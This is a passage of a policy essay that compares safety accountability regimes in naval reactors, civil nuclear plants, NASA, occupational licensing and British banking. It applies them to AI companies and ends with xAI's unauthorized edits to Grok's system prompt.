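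The gauge measured the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure. The open valve was at the top of this tank, so water rose towards it even while the reactor was losing water. Operators had learned never to let the tank fill. That habit is probably safer on a submarine, because a small reactor gives off much less heat after a shutdown. A panel light also misled the operators, because it went out when the valve received a signal to close, even if the valve stayed open.

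The Navy would have made its former operators at Three Mile Island requalify from the beginning if they had moved to a new ship. At the plant, they went through the utility's own training. The commission found that the utility had not asked them for access to their service records, so someone the Navy had disqualified could apply for a civil job without mentioning it.

### A licence with a weak examination

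In 1979, operators of civil nuclear plants already needed a personal licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Training at Three Mile Island met the NRC's standard, and the plant's candidates scored above the national average in the licensing examinations. The President's Commission on the accident there still judged the training greatly deficient, and blamed the standard as well as the utility. A candidate could fail the section on emergency procedures and still pass on the average mark. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, trained operators on a simulator that could not show the pressuriser level rising while the pressure fell, which is what the operators saw on the morning of the accident.

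The industry had also had a warning in September 1977, when operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, turned off the emergency cooling in a similar incident. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox wrote a memorandum urging the company to send operators clear instructions, but no new instructions followed. An NRC inspector spent about five months trying to interest his agency in the Davis-Besse incident, and finally went to two of its commissioners a week before the accident.

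The operators' licences showed only that they had passed the NRC's examination. Nobody had the job of checking whether the examination covered the emergencies that mattered.

### Rickover's testimony and two comparisons

Eight weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a House subcommittee asked Rickover how he kept naval reactors safe. In his *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN* (1979), he declined to judge the accident because the facts were not all in. He recalled that an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept breaking down had once asked him for a copy of a single procedure, which did not help. Rickover warned the members that every part of his programme depended on the others, and that they could not keep the parts they liked and discard those that were "too hard".

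He also described his schools' examinations. Students at Nuclear Power School had about 700 hours of classes, a long examination roughly every ten days and a four-hour final. The questions required essays, definitions or calculations, and were never multiple choice. Before students saw an examination, another member of staff took it as a trial and the head of the school had to approve it.

Two comparisons with civil practice drew on Rickover's testimony. Denton (1979), in *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs*, told the NRC's commissioners that the two systems were similar in several respects, including drills and requalification. Wegner (1980), in *Power Plant Staffing*, found so many differences in how the two systems chose and trained operators that he thought it impractical to list them all. Wegner, who had been Rickover's deputy, compared the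 testimony with documents from three utilities and visited no civil plants. Because both men relied on Rickover for the naval side, their agreement about the Navy is not independent confirmation of his account.

| Practice in 1979 | Navy | Civil plants |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination | Failing one section fails the whole paper | A good average can make up for a failed section |
| Repeated failure | Removal from the programme | Unlimited attempts, with waiting periods |
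| Emergency practice | Drills on a working plant | Talking through the steps at the panel, and often a simulator |
| Requalification | Every two years, with an examination every year | Every two years, run by the employer |
| Keeping in practice | At least two four-hour watches a month for the supervising officer | A new check after four months away from the job |
| Changes to procedures | Headquarters approves them, except in an emergency | The plant manager can often approve them |

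Wegner thought the Navy's written rules were similar to those for civil plants, but that the Navy enforced its rules. He wrote that about a third of those who started naval training did not finish, while utilities had people repeat a course until they passed. He expected that enforcing the existing civil rules would correct most of the problems the accident had exposed.

The commission's evidence only partly supports Wegner. Enforcement might have improved the plant's requalification programme, which left out required topics. But the initial licensing course already met the standard, which was shallow, so stricter enforcement would have produced more operators with the same gap. Wegner may also have been too confident about the Navy. He reported that it drew on thousands of questions and never set the same examination twice, but the Pencil Files at Charleston later showed that this was not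 true of every naval examination.

Wegner also found that at most of the utilities he examined, a site manager could change the plant's design or an operating procedure once he was personally satisfied that the change was sound. Some managers told their headquarters only afterwards. Wegner called this wrong and wanted a technical review by someone outside the manager's control. He also proposed a federal licence, which the NRC never created, for the technicians who repaired and tested reactor systems, since a bad repair could be as dangerous as a bad decision in the control room.

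### What changed after Three Mile Island

The NRC kept the individual licence and made it harder to earn and hold. An operator must now pass a written examination and an operating test that includes simulated emergencies. The licence covers a particular plant and lasts six years. The holder must take an operating test every year and a comprehensive written examination every two years, and must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter to keep the licence active. The agency can suspend or revoke the licence, and has required random drug and alcohol testing since about 1990.

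Civil nuclear plants did not adopt some naval practices. Wegner recommended that candidates who failed the licensing examination twice should not be allowed to retake it, but the NRC still lets them try again after a wait. The written examination now consists of multiple-choice questions, which Rickover had banned, and utilities can write it themselves, subject to the NRC's approval. Wegner also wanted an independent engineer on every shift with the power to order the plant into a safe condition. The NRC required a technical adviser, but the adviser has no authority over the shift supervisor.

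Civil plants adopted simulators before the Navy did. Rickover refused to train operators on them because an instructor could reset a wrong switch and carry on, which taught people that mistakes had no consequences. Wegner reported that some civil trainees got credit just for being in the simulator room. But a utility cannot damage a real reactor core for practice, and the accident had shown that operators needed training on several failures at once. In 1987 the NRC adopted rules that led nearly every plant to obtain a simulator of its own control room. The Navy has since added simulators to its own training.

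The utilities made the other large change themselves when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They chose as its first head Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had been the first captain of Nautilus. INPO sends a team to every plant about every two years to watch people work and give the plant an overall grade. Many of the inspectors work at other plants, so they recognise poor practice and can take good ideas back with them. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the companies at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The industry's insurer also takes the grades into account. A separate board that INPO supports accredits each plant's training, a job that the President's Commission had wanted the government to do.

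Joseph Rees explained in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies accepted this. After Three Mile Island they believed that another bad accident anywhere could close the whole industry, so each had a stake in how the others ran their plants. AI companies may come to feel the same way, but they would find it harder to let competitors see their work. Most American utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies and lost nothing by showing another utility how they worked, whereas an AI company that let a rival's engineers watch a training run could lose much of its technical lead.

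Peer pressure had limits even in the nuclear industry. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company did not change enough. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators there had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. It later fined the company $1.25 million and more than 30 operators individually. INPO's president then wrote to the company's directors condemning its management, and the top executives left. His letter had much more force while the plant was earning nothing and could not restart without the regulator's consent.

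### Did civil plants become safer?

American reactors' performance improved a great deal between 1980 and 2000. In 1980 a typical reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns for every 7,000 hours of operation, a little under a year. By 1990 it had fewer than two. According to the Energy Information Administration, reactors produced 56 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980, 66 per cent in 1990 and 88 per cent in 2000.

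Unplanned shutdowns fell fastest in the 1980s, while the new training, simulators and inspections were being introduced, so better operation is a plausible cause. But in the same decade the NRC ordered extensive changes to equipment, control rooms and emergency procedures, and utilities replaced unreliable pump controls that had often caused shutdowns. No group of plants received the new training without the new equipment, so nobody can tell precisely how much each contributed to the decline.

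Nuclear plants' output rose most in the 1990s, when the main training reforms were already in place. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, links a 10 per cent gain in operating performance to competition in electricity markets and the sale of plants to companies that specialised in running them. Output is also a doubtful measure of safety, because a plant can raise it by putting off an inspection as well as by repairing equipment before it breaks.

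Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025, compared with 85 of 94 a year earlier. The other five were one step below. But these ratings depend on what inspectors find and what plants report, and they have failed to reflect a serious danger before.

### Davis-Besse in 2002

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick still held back the reactor's water, and a break there would have caused a much larger leak than the stuck valve at Three Mile Island did.

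The acid came from the cooling water, which contains boron to help control the reactor. The water had leaked through a cracked nozzle for years. Rust clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which lasted only a couple of days instead of the usual month. Photographs from 2000 showed red-brown deposits running down the lid. The company had repeatedly put off a modification that would have let workers clean and inspect the lid's whole surface. In autumn 2001 the NRC wanted plants at risk of cracked nozzles to inspect them by the end of the year, but it let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002.

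By then the plant had licensed operators, an accredited training programme, INPO visits, resident NRC inspectors and top marks in the NRC's ratings. Most of these safeguards focused on how people ran the plant. The engineers who inspected the lid and described its condition to the regulator needed no personal licence for that work. The case therefore supports Wegner's old proposal to license people who maintain reactors as well as those who operate them, although a licence would not have removed the pressure to keep the plant running.

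The authorities did try to hold individuals responsible. Federal juries convicted two of the engineers of concealing information from the NRC. An NRC hearing board later found that the agency's staff had not proved that one of them, a manager, knew the statements were false, and it lifted his ban from nuclear work. Several people had drafted and approved the letters. At Naval Reactors, each would have been answerable for what they signed, but investigators would still have had to establish what each knew.

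The plant stayed shut for two years. INPO responded with principles on safety culture, in which it told companies to judge how people made decisions as well as how well they followed procedures.

### What NASA took from the Navy

Tolerated damage also preceded the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Foam had fallen off the shuttle's fuel tank on many flights, and managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem. When a large piece hit Columbia's wing during launch, engineers asked for photographs of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers refused.

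The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, chaired by the retired admiral Harold Gehman, looked for organisations that had handled comparable risks better than NASA. It chose two Navy programmes, Naval Reactors and the one for keeping submarines watertight, and the Aerospace Corporation, which checked rockets for the Air Force. The board admired the Navy programmes' strict control of technical requirements, their reluctance to grant waivers and their demand for minority opinions. At NASA, the shuttle managers who had to meet the launch schedule could also waive technical requirements that would have delayed it. The board recommended an independent authority that would control the technical requirements, decide on all waivers and have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

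The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for both the ships' performance and their reactors' safety. This works only if the director has the technical knowledge and the time in office to balance the two. NASA's administrators are political appointees who often serve for only a few years, which gave the board a reason to put more trust in separating these responsibilities instead. NASA had also lost some of the engineers it would have needed. The Department of Energy's *Meeting Summary* (2003) lists budget cuts, a much smaller technical workforce and contractors with strong incentives to meet production goals among the main organisational causes.

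NASA set up a centre of engineers who could investigate a problem without the permission of the programme concerned. In 2005 it put the new technical authority into practice under the chief engineer, who gave named experts a warrant to approve or refuse changes in their own field. This was the closest NASA came to Naval Reactors' signature authority. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, replaced the warrants with a system run through the heads of NASA's field centres. He kept the principle that engineering and safety staff should have a separate line of authority and separate funding, which NASA's rules still require.

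That June, the chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against the next shuttle launch because foam could still come off parts of the tank. They put their reasons in writing but did not appeal, because the crew could shelter in the space station if the shuttle were damaged. Griffin overruled them and accepted responsibility for the decision, and the shuttle flew safely in July. Much as it would have at Naval Reactors, the dissent reached the person in charge, who had to answer it. Griffin's decision may still have been a bad risk that happened to turn out well.

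The shuttle's later record is equally hard to interpret. It flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. It had lost two crews in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about two in three. NASA had also redesigned parts of the tank and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, which probably reduced the risk more directly than the new lines of authority did.

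### The Department of Energy's attempt

The Energy Department had the easiest access to naval practice, because half of Naval Reactors belongs to it. On 1 June 1993 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board recommended that the department improve the technical ability of the staff who supervised its nuclear weapons sites. The department promised a "significant and fundamental change" in training and qualification.

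Krahn thought better courses alone would not be enough for the department. Naval Reactors hires engineers as capable as the best people at its contractors, so that it can tell a contractor what is wrong with a design and how to proceed. He called this technical direction and contrasted it with the department's management oversight. An official who knows less than the contractor can check that a report has arrived but must largely trust its conclusions.

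In October 1999 the Department of Energy reported that it had set up a technical qualification programme and another for senior safety managers. The board closed its recommendation the following month, more than six years after issuing it. The existence of the programmes is little evidence that staff became more competent, and the department offered no comparison of their performance before and after. At a hearing in 2003, according to the department's summary, board members noted that the department was still owner, customer and regulator of the same sites, and that recent changes had shifted emphasis towards production. The department had adopted the qualification courses but had no single long-serving director with the authority to stop work at every site.

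### The Fitzgerald and the McCain

The Navy's conventional ships allow a comparison within the same service. On 17 June 2017, the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. On 21 August, another destroyer, USS John S. McCain, hit a tanker near Singapore, and ten died.

The McCain's captain saw his helmsman struggling to control both steering and speed in heavy traffic, and told another sailor to take over the speed. While making the change, the crew moved the steering to the second console without realising it, and thought it had failed. They slowed one propeller but not the other, and the ship swung across the tanker's path. Navy investigators found that several of the sailors controlling the steering were on loan from the cruiser USS Antietam, which had significantly different controls. They had received too little training on the McCain's,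 whereas a reactor operator on loan would have had to requalify before taking the controls.

On the Fitzgerald, the officer in charge of the watch did not call the captain when other ships came close, although his orders required it. The bridge team and the sailors at the radar screens below barely spoke to each other. Both ships belonged to a fleet that had let training lapse. That September, GAO reported that 37 per cent of the warfare certifications held by cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired, more than five times the share two years earlier. In 2003 the Navy had replaced months of school for new surface officers with computer discs to study on board, and some years later it restored only a short course.

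The Navy then ran a kind of test that its nuclear examinations have lacked. In early 2018 it put 164 junior officers through standard exercises in a simulator. Their own captains had qualified all of them to take charge of a watch. Assessors had no concerns about 27 of them, some concerns about 108 and significant concerns about 29. Captains who needed watchstanders had evidently been lenient examiners. The Navy has since lengthened the schools, required officers to log their hours on watch and introduced a series of assessments by people outside the ship. Officers must pass some of these assessments to continue their careers.

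Nuclear and surface crews differ in more than their qualifications, so the nuclear regime might not have prevented the collisions. Surface crews in Japan were short of people, and many sailors worked more than 100 hours a week. Submarines provide a better comparison, because the same nuclear-trained officers supervise the reactor and navigate the ship. In 2005 USS San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor. USS Connecticut hit another in 2021, and Navy investigators blamed poor navigation planning and poor work by the watch team. Neither crew had a reactor accident. Years of selection and reactor training had not made these officers equally careful in navigation, where the rules and inspections were different. This suggests that careful habits depend on the job and its supervision at least as much as on the people.

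### What travelled and what stayed behind

Examinations, simulated emergencies, outside inspectors and written dissent spread from the naval programme fairly easily, because an organisation can add them without changing who is in charge. Nobody outside it copied the director's interview with every officer candidate, the permanent removal of people who fail to qualify or headquarters approval of every procedure. Those practices require one office with power over every plant and every career. American utilities belonged to dozens of separate owners, and NASA changed its administrator too often for one person to build up such control.

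Civil nuclear power is the clearest success among these cases, and it had no such office. Its reforms lasted because several bodies kept checking one another. INPO's inspectors knew the work well enough to spot problems that good records concealed, and the NRC could close a plant that ignored them. Operators had to requalify throughout their careers on a simulator of the plant they ran. NASA's technical authority also lasted longest where it had its own budget and could take a disagreement to the administrator. The personal warrants depended on one policy and disappeared within about two years.

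## Studies of licensing and personal liability in other occupations

About one in five employed Americans aged 16 to 64 holds an occupational licence. Doctors and lawyers need one in every state, but dental assistants need one in Minnesota and not in Wisconsin. Economists use such differences between states to estimate how licensing affects pay, entry into an occupation and the quality of work.

### Effects on wages, entry and quality

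*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses government surveys from 2015 to 2018 covering 624,723 workers in 483 occupations. For each occupation in each state, Kleiner and Soltas calculated the share of workers who reported holding a government licence. They then looked at pay and employment where that share was unusually high for both the occupation and the state. The comparison is fair only if states do not license an occupation for reasons that also affect its pay or size.

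"A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States" estimates that licensing a whole occupation raises wages by 15 per cent and cuts employment by 29 per cent. It also finds that workers spend longer in education and enter the occupation later. The true effects are probably a little smaller, because many licensed people said in the survey used for these estimates that they had no licence.

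The researchers had no direct measure of quality, so they inferred it from what customers were willing to pay. Customers valued licensed work more, but only enough to offset about 80 per cent of the rise in prices. Licensing reduced the total value that workers and customers got from an occupation by about 12 per cent. Workers bore most of the loss, because higher pay made up for only about 60 per cent of the cost of the extra training.

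In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Chiara Farronato and colleagues came closer to measuring quality by using records from a website where homeowners hire tradespeople. Stricter state licensing was associated with higher prices and less competition, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. Customer ratings would miss much of the danger that an electrician's licence is meant to prevent, because homeowners may never notice wiring that could start a fire in ten years.

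A third study, *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020) by Mark Anderson and colleagues, examined deaths from pregnancy and childbirth in American states and cities that began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced these deaths by roughly 7 per cent, though places that passed these laws may also have been improving their hospitals, so licensing may not explain the whole reduction. The study is still better evidence about licensing in dangerous jobs than customer reviews are.

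### Why a few hundred dangerous jobs may differ

Kleiner and Soltas say that their main results do not show how licensing affects doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them, leaving no unlicensed group for comparison. By extrapolating from their results, they estimate that licensing in such occupations raises what customers would pay by about 50 per cent, enough to make it worth its cost.

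Their method also assumes that licensing affects only workers and their customers. They acknowledge that this assumption fails for some construction work, where an accident can injure a passer-by who had no say in choosing the builder. The worst harm from a frontier model would probably fall on people who had never bought access to it. A study of customers' willingness to pay would leave that harm out, although preventing it is the main reason to consider a licence.

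Economists usually justify licensing on the grounds that customers cannot judge competence themselves. A patient cannot easily tell a good surgeon from a bad one, so the state checks first. An AI company needs this help much less, because it interviews its engineers, reads their code and sees their results every week. The stronger argument for outside control is that the company may accept a risk that the public would refuse. An examination alone does little to solve that problem, since a competent engineer can still carry out a reckless instruction.

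The estimates for pay and employment may not carry over either. If 500 engineers earned an average of $1 million, a 15 per cent rise would cost $75 million a year, less than the price of a single large training run. Homeowners may put off a repair when electricians charge more, but a company that has spent billions on chips would be very unlikely to leave them idle to save on salaries. Delays in qualifying engineers would be a bigger problem for the company than higher pay. If examiners took six months to qualify each newcomer, the engineers already qualified would have to cover the extra shifts and would make more mistakes as they tired.

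In dangerous jobs, what a licensing requirement covers matters more than how hard it is to meet. In February 2009, a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing 50 people, after the captain responded to a stall warning by pulling the nose up. Congress then generally required new airline co-pilots to have 1,500 hours of flying experience, up from 250. This made it much harder to become an airline pilot, but it would not have disqualified either Colgan pilot, since both already had more than 1,500 hours. Regulators separately ordered better training in recovering from stalls, which addressed the captain's mistake.

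### The failed licence for software engineers

In 1998 Texas became the first state to license software engineers (Hadley, *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States*, 2022). The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, opposed licensing, calling it "premature" and doubting that it would make software more reliable. Programmers had not agreed on a body of knowledge that examiners could test, and a licence might have given the public false confidence. The computer scientist David Parnas supported licensing, arguing that people already trusted their lives to software and that there was enough established knowledge to test.

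The national council that writes American engineering examinations introduced one for software in 2013. It dropped the examination in April 2019, after only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Hadley blames limited interest outside Texas, generous exemptions and weak enforcement. Engineering laws commonly exempt people who work on their own employer's products, as most programmers do, so an engineer could skip the examination and keep the same job at the same pay.

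The low take-up of this voluntary examination is poor evidence about a compulsory licence. Few people would sit medical examinations if anyone could practise medicine without them. The low take-up suggests that a voluntary certificate will attract hardly anyone unless employers or the law demand it. Nobody found out whether the people who passed wrote safer software.

The ACM's objection is harder to dismiss, and it may apply even more strongly to AI. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, observes that AI developers come from many disciplines and share no settled account of good practice. A developer may never learn how a design choice affected people, whereas a doctor often sees the result of a treatment. Methods of training AI models also change so quickly that a national syllabus could be out of date before the first candidates took the exam.

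A narrower qualification would avoid some of these problems, because examiners would not first have to define AI engineering as a profession. Civil reactor operators hold licences for a particular plant, and an AI company could likewise examine engineers on its own training system, including its permissions, its alarms and how to halt a job.

Publishing a code of ethics would be much cheaper than any examination, but it seems to achieve little. Hadley cites an experiment in which McNamara and colleagues asked students and professional developers to make 11 ethical decisions about software. Those who had reviewed the ACM's code answered no differently from those who had not.

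### Named responsibility in British banking

After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It concluded in 2013 that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", which is close to Rickover's rule. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms. Two regulators run it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat customers and behave in markets.

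The PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020) describes a regime in which each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and the firm keeps a map showing who answers for what. The firm must also give certain duties, such as overseeing whistleblowing or outsourced work, to named people. A regulator approves senior managers before they start.

Senior managers must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they are responsible for. If that part breaks the rules, a regulator can fine or ban a manager who did less than a competent person in that post would have. Parliament first intended to make managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but an Act passed in May 2016, two months after the regime began, put the burden of proof on the regulators.

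A much larger group of staff below the senior managers does work that could seriously harm the firm or its customers. Their employer, rather than a regulator, decides whether they are fit for the job and recertifies them every year. A firm that wants to hire one of them must ask previous employers for references covering the past six years. Similar references between AI companies would make it harder for engineers who lose their qualification to avoid the consequences by changing employer.

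Carlos Abarca's case is the closest to AI work. He was chief information officer of TSB, a bank that moved its customers to a new computer system in April 2018 and left many of them unable to reach their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined him £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the supplier running the new system was ready. Checking the supplier was part of his job, so he could be held responsible without having written any faulty code.

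### What the evaluations found

In the PRA's survey, 94 per cent of senior managers said that the regime had improved behaviour in the industry. The PRA advised caution because it was asking firms it regulates about its own rules. Reid added in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that only about 120 of the 1,500 firms concerned had answered. An independent survey asked bank employees whether their senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong. The share who agreed rose from 58 per cent in 2016 to 66 per cent in 2019. The rise is encouraging, but the survey's membership had widened between those years, and it included no banks outside the regime for comparison.

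Penalties have been rare, and the journalist Huw Jones reported that lawyers were surprised by how few there had been. Between January 2016 and late 2020, the PRA opened investigations into 26 people, and most of the cases it completed concerned older rules. The first case under the new rules ended in 2018 with a fine for Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, who had tried to identify a whistleblower.

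Firms must also tell the regulators when they discipline someone for breaking the conduct rules. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such reports about senior managers and 104 about certified staff. It considered these numbers modest for a regime with about 7,850 senior posts. They could mean that people behaved well or that firms were reluctant to record misconduct. The PRA found that firms were nervous about hiring anyone with an adverse comment in a reference, and that employees knew this. Because a record can follow someone for six years, employees have a strong reason to fight a bad report, and sympathetic managers have a reason not to write one.

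The government now wants to keep the senior managers' duties and drop much of the rest. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) summarises 58 responses to a consultation that opened in July 2025. Firms with many certified staff complained of thousands of assessments a year with no clear benefit, and several respondents called the certificate a formality. A small minority defended it as a way to maintain accountability below senior management. Several firms said the prospect of personal accountability put off recruits from abroad, particularly Americans. Many respondents were firms that pay for the regime or bodies that represent those firms, so their complaints about its cost are more reliable than their view that it achieves little.

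Since 24 April 2026, a firm that suddenly needs a new senior manager has had 12 weeks to apply for approval, and the candidate can do the job until the regulators decide, according to the FCA (2026). Previously, the firm had to obtain approval within 12 weeks.

In October the regulators proposed ending certification for about 139,000 people. EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) reports that the FCA expects its proposals to save firms about £230 million a year, a little over half of what the regime costs them. Firms would still have to check that their staff were competent, but for some senior posts they would notify the regulators of an appointment without waiting for approval. The FCA conceded that it would have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm, and Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports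 a similar warning from lawyers. The plan depends on a bill that had passed the House of Lords and was before the Commons in late November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

The British certificate records an employer's judgement that someone is fit for a job, but it does not require the person to pass a common examination or handle a simulated emergency. Its decline is therefore weak evidence against naval qualification, which requires both. The decline does suggest that a similar scheme could deteriorate at any AI company that plans to have managers re-approve hundreds of engineers every year by filling in a form.

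### Reporting mistakes without punishment

People who can lose a licence over a mistake have a reason to hide it. American aviation faced this problem after a TWA airliner hit a hill near Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance to approach the airport allowed. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided hitting the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

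The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then invited pilots to report their mistakes, but many distrusted an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares a report. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and had not broken the rules in the previous five years. Crimes and accidents are not protected. Pilots, controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

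That total shows that people will report under these terms, but not how many crashes the reports prevented. Denmark offers a clearer before-and-after comparison. In 2001 it changed the law to give aviation staff confidentiality and protection from punishment if they reported their mistakes. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Some of the increase came from smaller events, which the new system also invited staff to report. But controllers are very unlikely to have begun making sixty times as many mistakes, so many must have gone unreported under the old system.

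Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) found a similar pattern in hospitals. She expected well-led nursing teams to make fewer medication errors, but among the eight units she studied, those with better-regarded managers had higher recorded error rates. An observer who did not know the rates found that staff in these units talked more openly about mistakes. A sample of eight units is too small to be conclusive, but the finding shows why an AI company should be wary of rewarding teams for reporting few incidents.

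Many airlines and hospitals have since adopted "just culture" policies, which treat honest mistakes as a chance to learn and reserve punishment for reckless or dishonest acts. Managers still have to tell the two apart, and the psychologist James Reason recommended asking whether another person with the same training might have done the same thing in the same circumstances. If so, punishing the individual will probably not prevent the next mistake.

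A written policy does not necessarily persuade staff that their mistakes won't be held against them. In a 2018 federal survey of American hospitals, only 47 per cent of answers on this topic were positive on average, and no other topic scored lower. A hospital also cannot promise that a prosecutor will follow its policy. In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse in Tennessee, took the wrong drug from an automated cabinet and gave it to a patient, who died. She admitted the mistake at once, but in 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide. Prosecutors said she had ignored several warnings, while her defenders said that nurses at the hospital had routinely overridden the cabinet's safeguards to get medicines in time.

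The threat of a lawsuit may also change behaviour without making anyone safer. *Defensive Medicine* (2019), by Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, tested this in American military hospitals, where service members on active duty could not sue over negligent treatment but family members treated there could. Hospital spending was about 5 per cent lower for patients who could not sue, with no measurable harm to their health. Military doctors do not pay damages themselves, but a successful claim can go on their record, so the study mostly measures the effect of a threat to reputation. Extra caution may be worth more against rare disasters, where its benefit might appear only once in several decades.

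### Who absorbs the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described another danger of personal accountability. She argued that the human operator nearest to an automated system can take the blame for its failure, which protects the system and its designers. She named this after a car's crumple zone, which takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

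One of her examples is Three Mile Island, where the operators took much of the blame although their instruments had misled them. Another is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at that height because the automation usually did it, then stalled the aircraft.

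An early self-driving car accident fits her argument closely. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, that the car's factory-installed emergency braking was off while the software was driving, and that the company had supervised its drivers poorly. Vasquez was at fault for her inattention. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, and the people there whose decisions were also at fault were never charged.

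An engineer watching a training run overnight could end up in Vasquez's position. If the monitors have produced forty false alarms that week and the engineer dismisses a forty-first that is real, the log will record the dismissal but may not record who set the alarm threshold or who decided that one person could watch six jobs.

Mittelstadt argues that problems in AI systems can rarely be traced to one team member or action, and that responsibility has to be assigned across everyone who influenced the design, training and configuration. This is a good objection to looking for one person to blame after a failure, but a weaker objection to assigning duties beforehand, as Naval Reactors and the British banks do. TSB, for example, could tell whose job it was to check the supplier without finding a single cause of its computer failure.

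Duties can also fall on managers, who control staffing, deadlines and budgets. American food safety law has imposed such duties for decades. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a national supermarket chain, after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. Park did not run the warehouse, but he had the authority to make sure somebody dealt with the rats. The Court accepted that an executive who was powerless to prevent a violation would have a defence.

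It is less certain that such duties prevent accidents. The evaluations of the British regime mostly report what managers think of it, and a manager who fears a fine may respond by collecting signatures from subordinates. But tying responsibility to authority at least answers Elish's complaint about fairness. It is reasonable to ask an engineer who can stop a training run immediately to explain why it continued. If the engineer needs consent from a vice-president who refuses to give it, the vice-president should have to explain. The company would have to log the request and the refusal, because otherwise investigators might find only the engineer's name.

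## What incidents at AI companies show about who may change a model

Early on 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, edited the system prompt of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other things. xAI reversed the edit and called it an "unauthorized modification". It admitted that the editor had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It did not name the editor or the person who should have stopped the change.

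Whether qualification would help at an AI company depends on how mistakes happen there: who could change the model, who had to agree to the change, who was watching and who could stop it.

### Edits to Grok's instructions

xAI had explained an earlier incident in much the same way. In February 2025, Grok briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, blamed an employee who had pushed through an unapproved change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The Decoder reports that xAI described this employee as a former member of OpenAI's staff.

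If the employee was new and did not know the rules, training might have prevented the February edit. xAI could also have withheld permission to edit the prompt until the employee had qualified. But blaming one person had not fixed the weakness, because three months later someone could still change the prompt without a colleague's consent. Whoever made the May edit knew how to change Grok's behaviour and probably knew about the review. Another examination would have done little to stop that person, and software that blocked the release of a new prompt until a second person approved it would have done more.

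xAI promised tighter controls afterwards. In the statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, the company undertook to publish Grok's prompts, to prevent employees from changing them without review and to have a team watching for bad answers at all hours. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot a strange instruction, though only once it is in use. The monitoring team is closer to a naval watch, but xAI did not say whether a member of the team could withdraw a prompt without asking a manager.

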